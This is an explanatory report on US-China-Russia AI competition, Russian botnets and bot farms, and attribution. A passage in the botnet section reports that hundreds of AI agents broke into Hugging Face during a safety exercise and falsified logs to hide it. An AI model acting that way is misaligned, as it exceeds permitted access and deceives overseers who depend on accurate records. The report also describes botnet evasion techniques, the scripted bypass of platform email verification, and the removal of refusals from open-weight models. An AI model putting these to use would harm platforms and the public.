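# AI rivalry between the United States, China and Russia: botnets, controls and negotiations

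## The three powers, and what botnets, agents and shutdown mean

The United States, China and Russia compete to build artificial intelligence (AI), try to limit one another's access to it, and have each run covert operations online. American and Chinese firms make the strongest AI systems. Russia makes none of these, but it regularly appears in records of hacking and online propaganda. Washington and Beijing have also begun to negotiate about AI. VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, reported that in September 2026 they agreed to set up a channel for warning each other of dangerous incidents. In those talks, the Trump administration calls AI "super intelligence", without implying that it exceeds human ability.

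One hypothesis is that the covert operations explain the diplomacy, because a government that has suffered or run campaigns by networks of machines might want machines that somebody can switch off. The best evidence for this would be an official explicitly making the link, since an analyst can draw one between almost any two events. Testing the hypothesis also requires careful use of the words "botnet", "agent" and "shutdown", which each have several ordinary meanings.

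### Who leads in AI, and by how much

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and American companies make them. Epoch AI, a research institute that measures AI progress, combines test results into its Capabilities Index. Every model at the top of that index since 2023 has come from the United States. In data through December 2025, Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

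US government tests in 2026 found similar lags. In April CAISI, the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, put DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, about eight months behind the frontier. Anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters and run it. In July CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June by the Beijing company Z.ai, performed about as well overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 of December 2025, a lag of six months. In hacking tasks it matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6 of February, a lag of four months.

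CAISI is part of the US government, so its verdicts on Chinese models deserve some caution. But it published its scores, and they help show why estimates of the lag differ. On a public set of software problems, GLM-5.2 scored 75% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 81%. On a test that CAISI wrote and keeps private, so that developers can't train on the answers, the scores were 42% and 78%. The gap may be wider partly because the private test is harder.

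Some observers thought the United States had already lost its lead. In July, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, had passed Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in the text ranking of Arena, a site where users vote on models' answers. Kimi K3 also cost 40% less. But Opus 4.8 was no longer Anthropic's best model, and votes measure which answers people like, which is a poor guide to performance on hard tasks. By late November, the concern was that China was falling behind. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) said Chinese models could lag by up to nine months and blamed, among other things, export controls and a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training a model on answers collected from a stronger one.

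Computing accounts for much of the gap. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself. China's share is smaller when capacity is counted by owner. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Chinese companies' share at just over 5% at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips and computing that they rent abroad. Epoch's median estimate is that chips smuggled into China through 2025 were equivalent to 660,000 Nvidia H100s, roughly a third of China's total AI computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a Chinese data centre in Inner Mongolia with the equivalent of some 81,000 H100s, or 7% of the capacity of the world's largest data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

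China is closer to the United States in AI than its computing power would suggest. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites an estimate by the think tank IFP that the top American labs have about 16 times as much computing as the Chinese ones. On past trends, that advantage alone should put the American labs about 13 months ahead, but the observed lead is six or seven months. ChinaTalk attributes the difference to the benefits of following closely: distillation, training data that gets cheaper after a few months, and techniques that are leaked or published. It acknowledges that the evidence for these numbers is thin. If they are roughly right, part of China's progress depends on American progress, which matters for any proposal to slow the American labs. China leads in AI publications, citations and patents, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

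Russia is far behind the United States and China, although Vladimir Putin said in 2017 that whoever led in AI would rule the world. *Putin Wanted AI Supremacy*, a Wall Street Journal article that the Greek newspaper To Vima carried around the end of 2025, reports that the best Russian model ranked 25th on the Russian-language version of Arena, below old versions of ChatGPT. According to the Journal's analysis of United Nations trade data, Russian imports of AI chips had fallen 84% from their pre-war level, and China and Hong Kong were supplying 92% of them, up from about 22% in 2021. Russian officials acknowledge that at least 100,000 IT specialists left the country in 2022 and have not returned.

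Sanctions may not be the only reason Russia lags in AI. bne IntelliNews' *Russia is not even a contender in the global AI race* (2026) summarises the economist Aleksei Kiselev, who blames weak courts and insecure property rights. The most successful technology businesses founded by Russians now operate abroad. They include Nebius, a Netherlands-based company with a contract to supply AI computing to Microsoft, and Plata, a digital bank in Mexico. Russian companies do use a lot of AI, and their use of rented graphics chips in the first half of 2026 was about six times that of a year earlier. However, the most common chip among the firms in one survey was Nvidia's A4000, a workstation card that isn't used to train frontier models.

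Russia borrows the AI technology it lacks, mostly from China. According to Yandex figures in Meduza's *Demand for Chinese AI models surged in Russia* (2026), the company's own models handled only 54% of the text on its business platform in the first half of the year, while Alibaba's Qwen handled 21.2% and DeepSeek 13.5%. Several "Russian" models are themselves built on Chinese ones. bne IntelliNews' *Russia adopts AI regulations, lags behind in the race* reports that tests traced the models of T-Bank and the telephone company MTS to Qwen. T-Bank says building on an existing model saves up to 90% of the cost of training one from scratch, according to The Russia Program's *Russia Is Drifting from U.S. to Chinese Technological Dependency*.

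This is hard to reconcile with Putin's statement, in To Vima, that "We cannot allow critical dependence on foreign systems." Governments call this goal sovereign AI, meaning models, data and computing that a state controls and no foreign supplier can withdraw. A downloaded open-weight model partly meets it. Alibaba cannot take back the copy of Qwen that T-Bank already has, though it can stop publishing new versions.

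Russia can be prominent in covert operations despite being so far behind in AI, mainly because the two activities need different things. A frontier model takes hundreds of thousands of chips and billions of dollars. A network of fake accounts or infected computers takes programmers, a modest budget and a state that directs or tolerates the work. An operation that does need AI can use a model built elsewhere. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) mentions a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, a Russian state outlet, who produced articles with Claude, an American model. A lag of seven months or even two years hardly matters for that kind of writing. This explanation is an inference from costs; the Russian government denies running such operations and has never offered it. Russia's prominence also doesn't show that its operations succeed. DiResta accepts that AI can raise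 the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but treats their effect on public opinion as an open question.

### Botnets, bot farms, models and agents

A botnet is a network of infected devices that one operator controls remotely. To build one, the operator spreads malicious software, usually through e-mail attachments or security flaws that owners have not fixed. Each infected device, often a home computer or router, then contacts a command server for instructions, usually without the owner noticing. The operator can order thousands of devices at once to send spam, flood a website with requests until it fails, or relay the operator's traffic so that it appears to come from a private home.

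None of this requires AI, and most botnets contain none. The early Russian spam botnets certainly had none. Their software filled the gaps in a template from lists of names, subject lines and links, which varied the messages enough to get past some filters. A spam agent is a program or automated account that sends unsolicited messages in bulk. It is an "AI spam agent" only if a model writes or directs the messages.

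A bot farm is a set of fake social media accounts that one operator runs with software. The operator registers the accounts, gives them photographs and life stories, and has the software post, like and repost on a schedule. The operator doesn't have to infect anyone's computer. Bot farms mostly serve influence operations, which are covert, coordinated attempts to change what a foreign public believes or does.

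A language model is a program that has learned from a vast amount of text to predict how a passage continues. Training adjusts billions of numbers, called parameters, to improve these predictions. To answer a question, the finished model predicts a fragment of a word, adds it to the text, and predicts the next one, and on its own it does nothing else.

An AI agent puts that model in a loop with software tools. Someone gives it a goal, and the model proposes an action, such as opening a web page or running a command. Ordinary software carries out the action and feeds the result back to the model, which proposes the next step. The loop can run for hours without a person. VOA, citing Reuters, reports that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. These agents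 were not a botnet, because their developer had started them deliberately and had not hijacked anyone's devices to run them, although hundreds of programs attacking together do resemble one.

| | What it consists of | Infected devices? | Language model? | How a defender stops it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Botnet | Other people's computers, routers and cameras | Always | Rarely | Seize the command servers and clean the devices |
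| Bot farm | Fake social media accounts | Not needed | Sometimes, to write posts | The platform deletes the accounts |
| Language model | Files of parameters and the software that runs them | Not needed | It is one | The provider closes the user's account; no one can recall a downloaded copy |
| AI agent | A language model with software tools | Not needed | Always | The operator ends the process and cancels its passwords |

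Journalists and officials use "AI botnet" for nearly all of these: a bot farm whose posts are written by a language model, malware that gets its instructions from a model, a large group of agents, and sometimes an ordinary botnet in the news. Readers learn little from the phrase unless they also know whether any devices were infected and what, if anything, the model did.

### Attribution

Attribution is a judgement, made with a stated level of confidence, about who was behind an operation. Investigators begin with technical traces such as server addresses, code reused from an earlier attack, the operators' working hours, the language settings of their computers, and payments for web domains. These traces tend to lead to a machine and occasionally to a person. Linking the person to an organisation, and the organisation to a government that gave the order, usually takes intelligence, such as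 intercepted messages, an informant, or access to the operators' computers.

American agencies express their confidence as low, moderate or high. The level describes the quality of the sources and the reasoning, and even a high-confidence judgment can be wrong. Agencies with the same material can differ in their confidence. In January 2017 the CIA and the FBI had high confidence that Putin had wanted to improve Donald Trump's chances of election, while the National Security Agency had only moderate confidence.

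Denial is easy because operators rent servers in third countries and states work through criminals and contractors whom they can disown. The accusing government also often keeps its best evidence secret, because publishing an intercept would reveal which line it is tapping. Attackers can also plant false traces. The malware that disrupted the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics contained code that imitated the work of North Korean hackers, but American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers with the attack.

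Language models somewhat change the evidence an attack leaves. An operator who uses a commercial model leaves prompts and account details with the company that runs it. Running an open-weight model on a private server avoids this, and the operator can also remove the model's refusals, as CAISI points out. Agents pose a harder problem. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, in an interview with VOA, distinguishes accidents and unexpected behaviour in AI research from deliberate attacks with AI. The affected hospital or ministry sees the same intrusion in both cases, and a government that denies ordering it may be telling the truth.

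### Shutdown, coexistence and suppression

People who call for "shutting AI down" may have any of four acts in mind:

- Stopping a running system, as when a company cuts off an agent that has wandered into someone else's network.
- Pausing training: a developer halts work on a new model, adds safeguards, and resumes some weeks later.
- Disabling a rival's computing, for example by sabotaging the cooling of a foreign data centre.
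- Ending a line of development for good, as the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 set out to do with germ weapons.

An operator can stop its own system in minutes and restart it the next day. Sabotaging a foreign data centre is a hostile act and could start a war. A permanent ban needs many governments to agree and a way for each to check that the others comply. Two weaker measures are often called shutdowns too. ChinaTalk distinguishes between slowing development, for instance by limiting how much computing a lab may use, and delaying releases, where the lab keeps building but withholds the finished model from the public for longer.

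"Coexistence" is ambiguous too. In diplomacy, peaceful coexistence is the principle that rival powers avoid war and confrontation; China and India wrote it into an agreement in 1954. In discussions of AI, the word can mean people living alongside AI systems, as when a bank has an AI agent answer customers and a clerk handle complaints. A government can favour one and be wary of the other, as Beijing would if it wanted calm relations with Washington and tight limits on chatbots.

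Suppression has three targets. A state may keep technology from a rival, as the United States did in 2022 when it banned sales of advanced chips to Russia. It may restrict AI at home, and Russia adopted its first law regulating AI in July 2026, according to bne IntelliNews. Or it may dismantle a hostile network, as when police obtain a court order and take over the servers that control a botnet, so that the infected devices no longer receive commands. An official can support chip bans and botnet seizures while wanting his own country's AI to advance as fast as possible, so his support for either is weak evidence that he wants AI itself to stop.

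## Russian spam botnets and their use by military intelligence

Russian criminals built the early spam botnets to make money. By 2018 the United States was accusing the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, of running a botnet of hijacked routers, and in 2024 it reported that the GRU had taken over a network that criminals had set up. Each of these networks also raised the practical problem of how to stop software running on thousands of machines in different countries, and AI agents now raise the same problem.

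### How Storm worked

The Storm botnet spread only by e-mail. *Measurements and Mitigation of Peer-to-Peer-based Botnets* (Holz, Steiner and colleagues, 2008) dates the first message the researchers caught to 29 December 2006. It wished the reader a happy new year and carried the malware as an attachment. Later messages posed as greeting cards or news, and the botnet got its name from a batch about a windstorm that hit Europe in January 2007. At times Storm produced more than 10% of the spam that reached the researchers' trap addresses.

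Investigators usually stopped a botnet by finding its command server's address in a captured copy of the malware and getting that server taken offline. This didn't work on Storm, because its infected computers joined a peer-to-peer network, in which each machine stores the addresses of a few others and passes requests along. Storm first used Overnet, an existing file-sharing network, and later a private copy of it.

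The operator and the infected machines found each other through information that the operator left on the network under labels both could compute. A copy of the malware could compute 32 labels each day, and the operator could compute the same ones in advance. The network stored each item on about 20 computers, so cleaning one of them left the item available on the others.

A very small number of well-hidden master servers controlled Storm. The information in the boxes led an infected machine to a relay, itself an infected computer, which passed on orders from these servers. When a relay failed, the machines behind it switched to another. According to *Spamalytics* (Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues, 2008), the master servers were typically hosted by "bullet-proof" companies, which ignore complaints.

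Holz and colleagues found that Storm did not check who had left a message, so they tried to disrupt it by flooding one label with junk. Within minutes Storm's own messages had almost disappeared from ordinary search results, but a more exhaustive search could still find them, and they came back when the flooding stopped. Anyone who wanted to silence Storm this way would have had to jam all its labels continuously and hope that the operator didn't change the software.

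Nobody knows how big Storm was, and estimates in September 2007 ranged from one million to 50 million computers. Between December 2007 and February 2008, Holz and colleagues counted between 5,000 and 40,000 online at once in Storm's private network. Their counts aren't directly comparable with the earlier estimates, because they left out infected computers that were switched off and were made after Storm's peak. Microsoft said in September 2007 that its removal tool had cleaned about 274,000 machines, so the total had certainly been well above 40,000. But 50 million looks like a guess, and the device counts that governments and companies give for later botnets deserve similar caution.

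### What 28 sales imply

Estimates of Storm's income were also unreliable. An IBM researcher's claim that its spam earned "millions and millions of dollars every day" circulated without public data to support it. Kanich and colleagues set out to measure how often the spam led to a sale, without sending any spam themselves.

The researchers infected eight computers of their own, which Storm then used as relays. As Storm's instructions passed through, the researchers' software replaced links to an online pharmacy with links to a harmless copy they had built. People received the spam they would have received anyway, but anyone who clicked landed on the copy. Visitors could fill a shopping basket, but the site returned an error message when they tried to check out, so the researchers never handled anyone's payment details.

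Over 26 days in the spring of 2008, Storm directed machines connected to these relays to send 347,590,389 pharmacy e-mails. Mail servers accepted roughly 82.7 million of them. Spam filters caught or readers ignored nearly all of these, and the site received 10,522 visits. Only 28 visitors tried to buy something, or one for every 12.4 million e-mails. Their attempted purchases totaled $2,731.88, though some of the 28 might not have paid.

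That is about $7.90 in sales per million e-mails. Pharmacies of this kind seem to have paid the spammer around half of each sale, or about $4 per million e-mails. Hiring someone to send a million spam e-mails reportedly cost nearly $80, so a customer who paid that price would have lost about 95% of the money.

Storm went on sending pharmacy spam anyway, and the researchers suspected that its operators were working for themselves. The pharmacy campaign and the campaigns that spread Storm's malware targeted almost the same mix of e-mail addresses, and only the operators had reason to spread the malware. If the operators were working for themselves, their main cost was the pay of perhaps two or three good programmers, however many messages they sent. The researchers thought they had seen about 1.5% of the botnet. On that estimate, the whole botnet's pharmacy spam would have brought in about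 $3.5 million a year before the pharmacy took its share.

Cheap automation can therefore make a tiny success rate profitable if the sender doesn't have to buy the machines, but it also leaves the sender exposed to small changes in cost. Kanich and colleagues concluded that better defences might make such a business unprofitable, though they warned strongly against applying their rates to other campaigns, and 28 is a small sample. Their 2008 study also didn't test whether more convincing messages, such as those a language model can write, would sell more.

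Spam was more effective at infecting computers than at selling pills. The researchers also intercepted e-mails that spread Storm itself and replaced the malware with a harmless program. About one e-mail in 230,000 led somebody to run it, a rate more than 50 times that of attempted purchases. The researchers estimated that such campaigns could add between 3,500 and 8,500 machines a day to the botnet.

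A low success rate matters even less to an intelligence service than to a spammer, because the service doesn't need sales and one password from a defence ministry might justify millions of failed attempts.

### The man behind Storm

The Justice Department's case summary, *United States v. Peter Levashov*, identifies Storm's operator as Peter Levashov, a Russian who ran botnets from the late 1990s until 2017. Waledac and then Kelihos followed Storm. Microsoft took down an early version of Kelihos in 2011, but the botnet had infected at least 50,000 computers by the time Spanish police arrested Levashov in Barcelona in April 2017. He used it to send spam, steal passwords and install other criminals' malware, and he offered these services to anyone who paid.

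The American authorities dismantled Kelihos within days of Levashov's arrest, using a new legal power. Since December 2016, Rule 41 of the federal rules of criminal procedure has allowed a single judge to authorise remote searches of hacked computers in five or more judicial districts. A botnet can have machines in all 94 districts, so separate warrants had been impractical. Levashov pleaded guilty in 2018, and in 2021 a judge sentenced him to the time he had already served.

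At a hearing in Spain, Levashov said he was a military officer who had spent a decade collecting information on opposition parties for United Russia, the ruling party, according to the Taipei Times (2018). The party called this "nonsense". Levashov was fighting extradition to the United States at the time, so he had a reason to make his case look political. The German broadcaster DW reports that his lawyers made a similar argument, but the Spanish court extradited him anyway. Russia filed a competing extradition request. It may have wanted to protect an asset, or to keep a Russian citizen out of an American court, as it might for any citizen.

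There is better evidence that someone used Levashov's botnet for politics. During Russia's 2012 presidential election, Waledac/Kelihos sent e-mails to Russian addresses with links to fake news stories saying that Mikhail Prokhorov, a businessman running against Putin, had come out as gay. Krebs on Security (2018), a cybercrime news site, reports this and adds that nobody had accused Levashov of election meddling. If the e-mails helped anyone, they helped Putin, but Levashov rented out his network, and the customer could have been a government office, a party worker or a private supporter.

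### GameOver ZeuS

GameOver ZeuS is the best-known case of a criminal botnet that may also have been used for spying. American prosecutors say that Evgeniy Bogachev, a Russian, ran it to steal online banking passwords and empty accounts. The FBI estimated in 2014 that it had infected between 500,000 and one million computers and caused losses of more than $100 million. Like Storm, it used peer-to-peer control.

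In June 2014 the Justice Department obtained court orders in Pittsburgh that let it redirect infected computers to a government-controlled server, while police in several other countries seized equipment. A rebuilt version of the botnet appeared the following month without the peer-to-peer network. Bogachev stayed in Russia. The United States offered $3 million for information leading to his arrest, and he has never stood trial.

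The claim that the botnet was used for intelligence comes mainly from Fox-IT, a Dutch security company that helped the FBI investigate the gang. In 2015 it reported that somebody had used the botnet to search infected computers in Georgia, Turkey and Ukraine for government secrets and the names of intelligence officers. This information would be of little use to bank thieves, and the searches matched Russia's interests, including its conflict with Ukraine.

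This is fairly good evidence that someone with access to GameOver ZeuS was looking for intelligence, but much weaker evidence of who, if anyone, asked for it. Bogachev might have been working under orders, trading documents for protection, or collecting material on his own, hoping to sell it. Fox-IT published no order or payment from a Russian agency, and no court has tested the claim.

### The GRU's router botnets

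In 2018, American officials named the Russian state itself as the operator of VPNFilter. Researchers at Cisco, a maker of network equipment, estimated that this malware had infected at least 500,000 routers and storage devices in 54 countries. It could steal passwords passing through a router and disable the device. Restarting an infected router removed part of the malware, but a small component survived and tried to download the rest again. The FBI obtained a court order to seize a web address that this component relied on, then asked owners to restart their routers.

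The Justice Department at first attributed VPNFilter to APT28, a GRU hacking group also known as Fancy Bear. American and British agencies later attributed it to Sandworm, a different GRU group. The attribution to Russia did not change, but the correction shows how much easier it can be to identify a government than a unit within it.

Sandworm apparently began replacing VPNFilter the next year. British and American agencies exposed the successor, Cyclops Blink, in February 2022, the month Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The Justice Department (2022) describes a two-tier botnet in which some infected network devices controlled thousands of others. In a court-authorised operation that March, the FBI copied and removed the malware on the controlling devices, which cut the GRU off from the other devices.

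This did not clean the devices in the lower layer. The Justice Department told owners that they still had to fix the flaw the GRU had used to get in, or somebody else could exploit it.

The network that the FBI disrupted in January 2024 began as a criminal botnet. According to Help Net Security's *U.S. authorities disrupt Russian intelligence’s botnet* (2024), criminals had installed malware called Moobot on Ubiquiti routers whose owners had never changed the publicly known factory password. GRU hackers then used Moobot to add their own files and turned the network into a tool for spying on governments, armed forces and companies. The Justice Department counted hundreds of routers in it, far fewer than in VPNFilter. With a court's permission, the FBI used Moobot to send commands to the routers and delete files.

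Ullrich (2024), in *Take Downs and the Rest of Us*, asked why state hackers use simple home devices, which more often attract crude malware. Mail providers block addresses that send too much spam, so spammers began relaying their messages through strangers' computers, which had clean records. Spies gain the same cover by relaying their traffic through home routers, which partly explains their interest in these devices. The United States has also used court orders against router botnets that it links to China, including the KV Botnet, which Cybersecurity Dive mentions alongside Moobot.

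The GRU continued to exploit routers after losing the Moobot network. In April 2026 the Justice Department announced Operation Masquerade, which targeted a network of compromised TP-Link routers. GRU Unit 26165, the unit behind APT28, had been exploiting them since at least 2024. Cybersecurity Dive names the same group as the user of the Moobot network. The unit had stolen the passwords of thousands of routers worldwide, and those in the United States were spread across more than 23 states.

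When someone opens a website, the router sends a request to a directory server for the site's numerical address. Unlike the operators of the earlier networks, the GRU changed the routers' settings so that these requests went to its own servers. It took over routers indiscriminately, then used software to pick out the requests that interested it. For selected targets, its servers gave a false address that led to an imitation of a real service, such as Microsoft's web e-mail, and the GRU collected passwords and messages. As with Storm's spam, automation made it practical to reach a great many people in order to get results from a few.

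The FBI sent the American routers commands that collected evidence, restored the correct settings and closed off the GRU's original way in. A government needs to justify changing settings on private property without first asking the owner. The Justice Department says that it tested the commands extensively, that they did not collect the content of users' communications, and that owners can reverse the changes with a factory reset. The operation covered only routers in the United States, leaving those elsewhere for their owners or other governments to fix.

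There is no sign of a language model in any of these botnets. LAMEHUG, Russian malware that does query one, became public only in 2025. The announcement of Operation Masquerade doesn't mention AI, although it came only five months before Washington and Beijing agreed on their channel for AI incidents. American officials treated the routers as an espionage and ordinary network security problem. They also needed only an American judge's permission to act, so these takedowns give little reason to think that botnets pushed Washington into negotiating.

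### Did the state direct the criminals?

Moobot is the clearest case of Russian intelligence using a criminal botnet, but it is poor evidence that the state directs criminals. The routers had publicly known factory passwords and were already infected with the malware, so the GRU could have gained access to them without the criminals' help, and possibly without their knowledge. Help Net Security describes the people who installed Moobot as "non-GRU cybercriminals" and reports no agreement between them and the GRU.

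The careers of Levashov and Bogachev are better evidence of state tolerance than of state direction. Levashov ran botnets for nearly two decades and was arrested only when he travelled to Spain, and Bogachev has avoided arrest by staying in Russia. A government can benefit from such people without giving them orders. It might ask for an occasional favour, or leave them alone as long as they rob foreigners. Incompetent or corrupt policing would have much the same result.

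American prosecutors have alleged direct control in other cases. In 2017, for example, they charged two officers of the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, with directing and paying criminal hackers who broke into Yahoo and other e-mail accounts. One of the hackers, Karim Baratov, who was living in Canada, pleaded guilty. The indictment names the officers and describes what they asked for and paid, and nothing comparable is public for Storm, GameOver ZeuS or Moobot.

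## Russian bot farms, from the Internet Research Agency to Meliorator

The FSB also features in the American case against Meliorator, a Russian program that created and ran fake accounts on X, formerly Twitter. About eight years before Meliorator, the Internet Research Agency, a company in St Petersburg, was hiring people to run false American personas by hand. Software later took over much of that work, but Meliorator's accounts did not attract the audience that the agency's staff had built.

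### Posing as Americans, in shifts

The fullest account of the agency is the Justice Department's *United States of America v. Internet Research Agency LLC*, a February 2018 indictment of 13 Russians and three companies. Most of the agency's money came from Concord, a group of companies controlled by Yevgeny Prigozhin, a businessman with Russian government contracts. In April 2014 the agency formed a department, sometimes called the "translator project", to target American audiences. By July 2016 the department had more than 80 employees.

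Employees called specialists ran the false personas. They worked day and night shifts so that their posts appeared at plausible American hours, and they had lists of American holidays to write about. Managers reviewed the posts and advised on the mix of text, pictures and video. They also advised on which accounts should post and which should promote the others. In September 2016 a reviewer told the specialist who ran Secured Borders, a Facebook group about immigration, to criticise Hillary Clinton more. The Washington Times (2018) reported that a former employee described 12-hour days with strict targets for posts and comments.

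The staff connected through rented servers in the United States to hide their location. They registered hundreds of e-mail accounts with American providers and used stolen social security numbers to open PayPal accounts. Many of the agency's groups had hundreds of thousands of followers by 2016, and a Twitter account posing as the Tennessee Republican Party passed 100,000.

The staff also persuaded real Americans to act for them. For rallies in Florida, they paid one person to build a cage on a flatbed truck and another to dress as Clinton in a prison uniform. On 12 November 2016, after Trump's victory, the agency organised one rally in New York to support him and another to protest against his election. This fits the aim, quoted in the indictment, of spreading distrust of the candidates and "the political system in general".

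The agency's monthly budget for all of Project Lakhta, Concord's wider programme, exceeded $1.25 million in September 2016. The project also targeted Russians and people in other countries. Meduza (2018) cites records of about 500 employees and roughly $1 million a month, or some $2,000 per employee. At that average, 80 people working on the United States would have cost very roughly $160,000 a month. The agency spent thousands of dollars a month more on advertisements.

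After the indictment, a 2018 Justice Department complaint described Project Lakhta as still operating behind a dozen company names. US Cyber Command, the military's hacking force, disrupted the Internet Research Agency's internet access around that year's midterm elections. In 2022 the security company Recorded Future linked the agency to "Nora Berka", an account that denigrated Democrats and aid to Ukraine on the small platform Gab. Such accounts reached far fewer people than the 2016 campaign had, according to Business Standard's *Russia reactivates its trolls and bots ahead of the US midterms*.

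The charges have never gone to trial. Prosecutors dropped those against Concord in 2020 and could not bring the Russian defendants to court. But after years of denials, Prigozhin said in February 2023 that he had founded and run the agency. He led a mutiny that June and died in a plane crash in August.

### Did the tweets change votes?

Followers and rallies show that the agency reached people, but not that it changed their minds. *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023) tested whether it changed them by linking people's survey answers to their Twitter feeds. The polling company YouGov surveyed the same people in April 2016, in October and shortly after the election. They had agreed to share their Twitter account details and roughly matched the voting-age public demographically, according to New York University's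 summary, *Exposure to Russian Twitter campaigns in 2016 presidential race* (2023).

Eady and colleagues counted how many posts from Russian influence accounts had appeared in the feeds of 1,496 respondents. They called this exposure, although a post can appear in a feed without anyone reading it. Most of the exposure was incidental, because ordinary accounts that the respondents followed had retweeted the posts. From this sample, they estimated that 32 million Americans might have seen at least one Russian post.

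Exposure to the Russian posts was extremely uneven. One percent of respondents, or about 15 people, accounted for 70% of it, and 10% accounted for 98%. In the last month of the election campaign, respondents' feeds contained an average of about four Russian posts a day, with a median of zero, compared with an average of 106 posts from national news organisations and 35 from politicians. People who called themselves strong Republicans received about nine times as many Russian posts as Democrats or independents did, so the posts mostly reached people who probably supported Trump already.

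The researchers compared each person's views before the campaign and just before the election on eight issues, including tariffs on China and a wall on the Mexican border. Greater exposure was not associated with a shift toward Trump's positions or a growing belief that the candidates were far apart. Because a small study can miss a real effect, the researchers also tested how large a relationship their data could rule out. For 17 of 18 outcomes, they could exclude anything above 0.2 standard deviations, which is usually considered a small effect.

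They found no meaningful relationship between exposure and votes either. Their model estimated that support for Trump was 0.18 percentage points lower under the exposure people actually had than it would have been under none, with a 90% interval from 1.15 points lower to 0.78 points higher. Only about a fifth of American adults used Twitter, so even a rise of 0.78 points among them would come to less than 0.2 points across the electorate. Trump won Wisconsin by 0.77 points.

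The study did not randomly assign people to see Russian posts, so another difference between heavy and light users could have hidden an effect. Because so much of the exposure was concentrated among a few people, most of them committed Republicans, the data also provide little evidence of how undecided voters would have reacted. The researchers examined only Twitter posts and could not assess the agency's Facebook groups or the hacking and leaking of Democrats' e-mails. They also note that the discovery of a foreign campaign can itself damage trust in elections.

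### How Meliorator worked

In July 2024 the Justice Department announced that it had disrupted a bot farm built with software called Meliorator. A deputy editor-in-chief of RT, the Russian state broadcaster, had organised its development in 2022, when RT's leaders wanted ways other than television to reach people. In early 2023 an FSB officer set up a "private intelligence organization" that included RT employees, with approval and money from Putin's presidential administration. The group's members had access to the bot farm.

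The FBI's *State-Sponsored Russian Media Leverages Meliorator Software for Foreign Malign Influence Activity* (2024), an advisory written with American, Dutch and Canadian partners, describes how the software worked. Operators used a control panel called Brigadir, which had one tab for "souls", the false identities, and another for "thoughts", the actions those identities could carry out. A back-end program called Taras carried out the operators' commands.

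To make a soul, an operator chose a type of persona and set any details that mattered, such as its location or politics. Taras filled in the rest and stored the identity in a database. The FBI says that AI generated the profile photographs. It also says that Meliorator obtained photographs and biographical details through Faker, a freely available tool. Programmers normally use Faker to fill test databases with invented names and addresses, which doesn't require AI.

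Ordinary scripts registered the accounts. X e-mails new users a code to check that their e-mail address is real. Meliorator's operators owned the e-mail domains, so the codes arrived on their own server, where a script copied each one and sent it back to X. Another script gave each account an IP address in the country where its persona supposedly lived.

An operator assigned a thought to one soul or a whole group, and the software logged in and posted, liked, reposted or commented. The FBI lists "formulating messages" to suit each type of persona among Meliorator's capabilities, but it does not describe a language model writing them. Three of the four sample posts that the Justice Department described were videos of Putin, which did not require a language model. The FBI's director, Christopher Wray, referred to "AI-generated foreign disinformation", so investigators may have had evidence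 that they did not publish. In the published evidence, AI supplied the faces and scripts did nearly everything else. That isn't enough to call Meliorator an AI spam agent, and it certainly wasn't an AI agent choosing its own actions.

The FBI judged that Meliorator's most authentic-looking accounts were ones that the software had assembled, without AI, from data collected from websites. Accounts with complete profiles and generated photographs did most of the posting, while nearly empty ones mostly added likes. Meliorator could also answer private messages but generally didn't, because a reply might start a conversation that somebody would have to keep up in real time. A capable chatbot could have done that, which suggests that the operators had not connected one.

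### The July 2024 seizure

The investigation began with a tip from an unnamed American agency. According to Talking Points Memo's *Feds Say They've Unraveled A Russian Bot Network*, X then gave the FBI the e-mail addresses behind suspicious accounts. Many of the addresses used domains bought under a fictitious name from an Arizona company. The FBI followed a linked Google account through a series of recovery addresses to an RT employee's phone number. This is good evidence of a link to RT. The claims about the FSB officer and the Kremlin's approval come from the tip, and the public cannot check the agency's basis for them.

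The FBI seized two domains, mlrtr.com and otanmail.com, and obtained a warrant to search 968 X accounts. X had already removed many of these accounts, and it suspended those that were still active. CyberScoop's *US, international authorities seize Russian AI bot farm* incorrectly reported that the FBI had seized the accounts too. Without the domains, the operators could no longer use email addresses on them to receive codes from X or register more accounts. They could still buy other domains, since the software and the people who wrote it were in Russia.

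Lisa Monaco, then deputy attorney general, promised to "shut down bot farms". She meant dismantling a hostile network and did not mention stopping AI development. Anna Belkina, RT's head of communications, responded with a joke, telling CyberScoop that she was happy to tend her own farm of mostly tomatoes and strawberries.

### What the software saved

Meliorator's clearest advantage was that it saved labour. The agency's American department needed more than 80 people to run hundreds of accounts, while Meliorator's operators could direct a group of accounts with one instruction. The Justice Department did not publish Meliorator's budget or staff numbers, so nobody can calculate the saving. Once the software worked, an extra account would have cost very little, and the main expense was probably paying a few programmers, as with Storm's spam.

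Meliorator's 968 accounts were not clearly a larger operation than the Internet Research Agency's, and there is no sign that they had a comparable audience. The account that posted one of the Putin videos had 23 followers, and the FBI did not report how many people the others reached. Meliorator automated account creation and clicking, which had never been the difficult part of finding an audience. The agency's staff had spent years building groups around religion, race and immigration, and they also tracked which posts did well and talked to activists.

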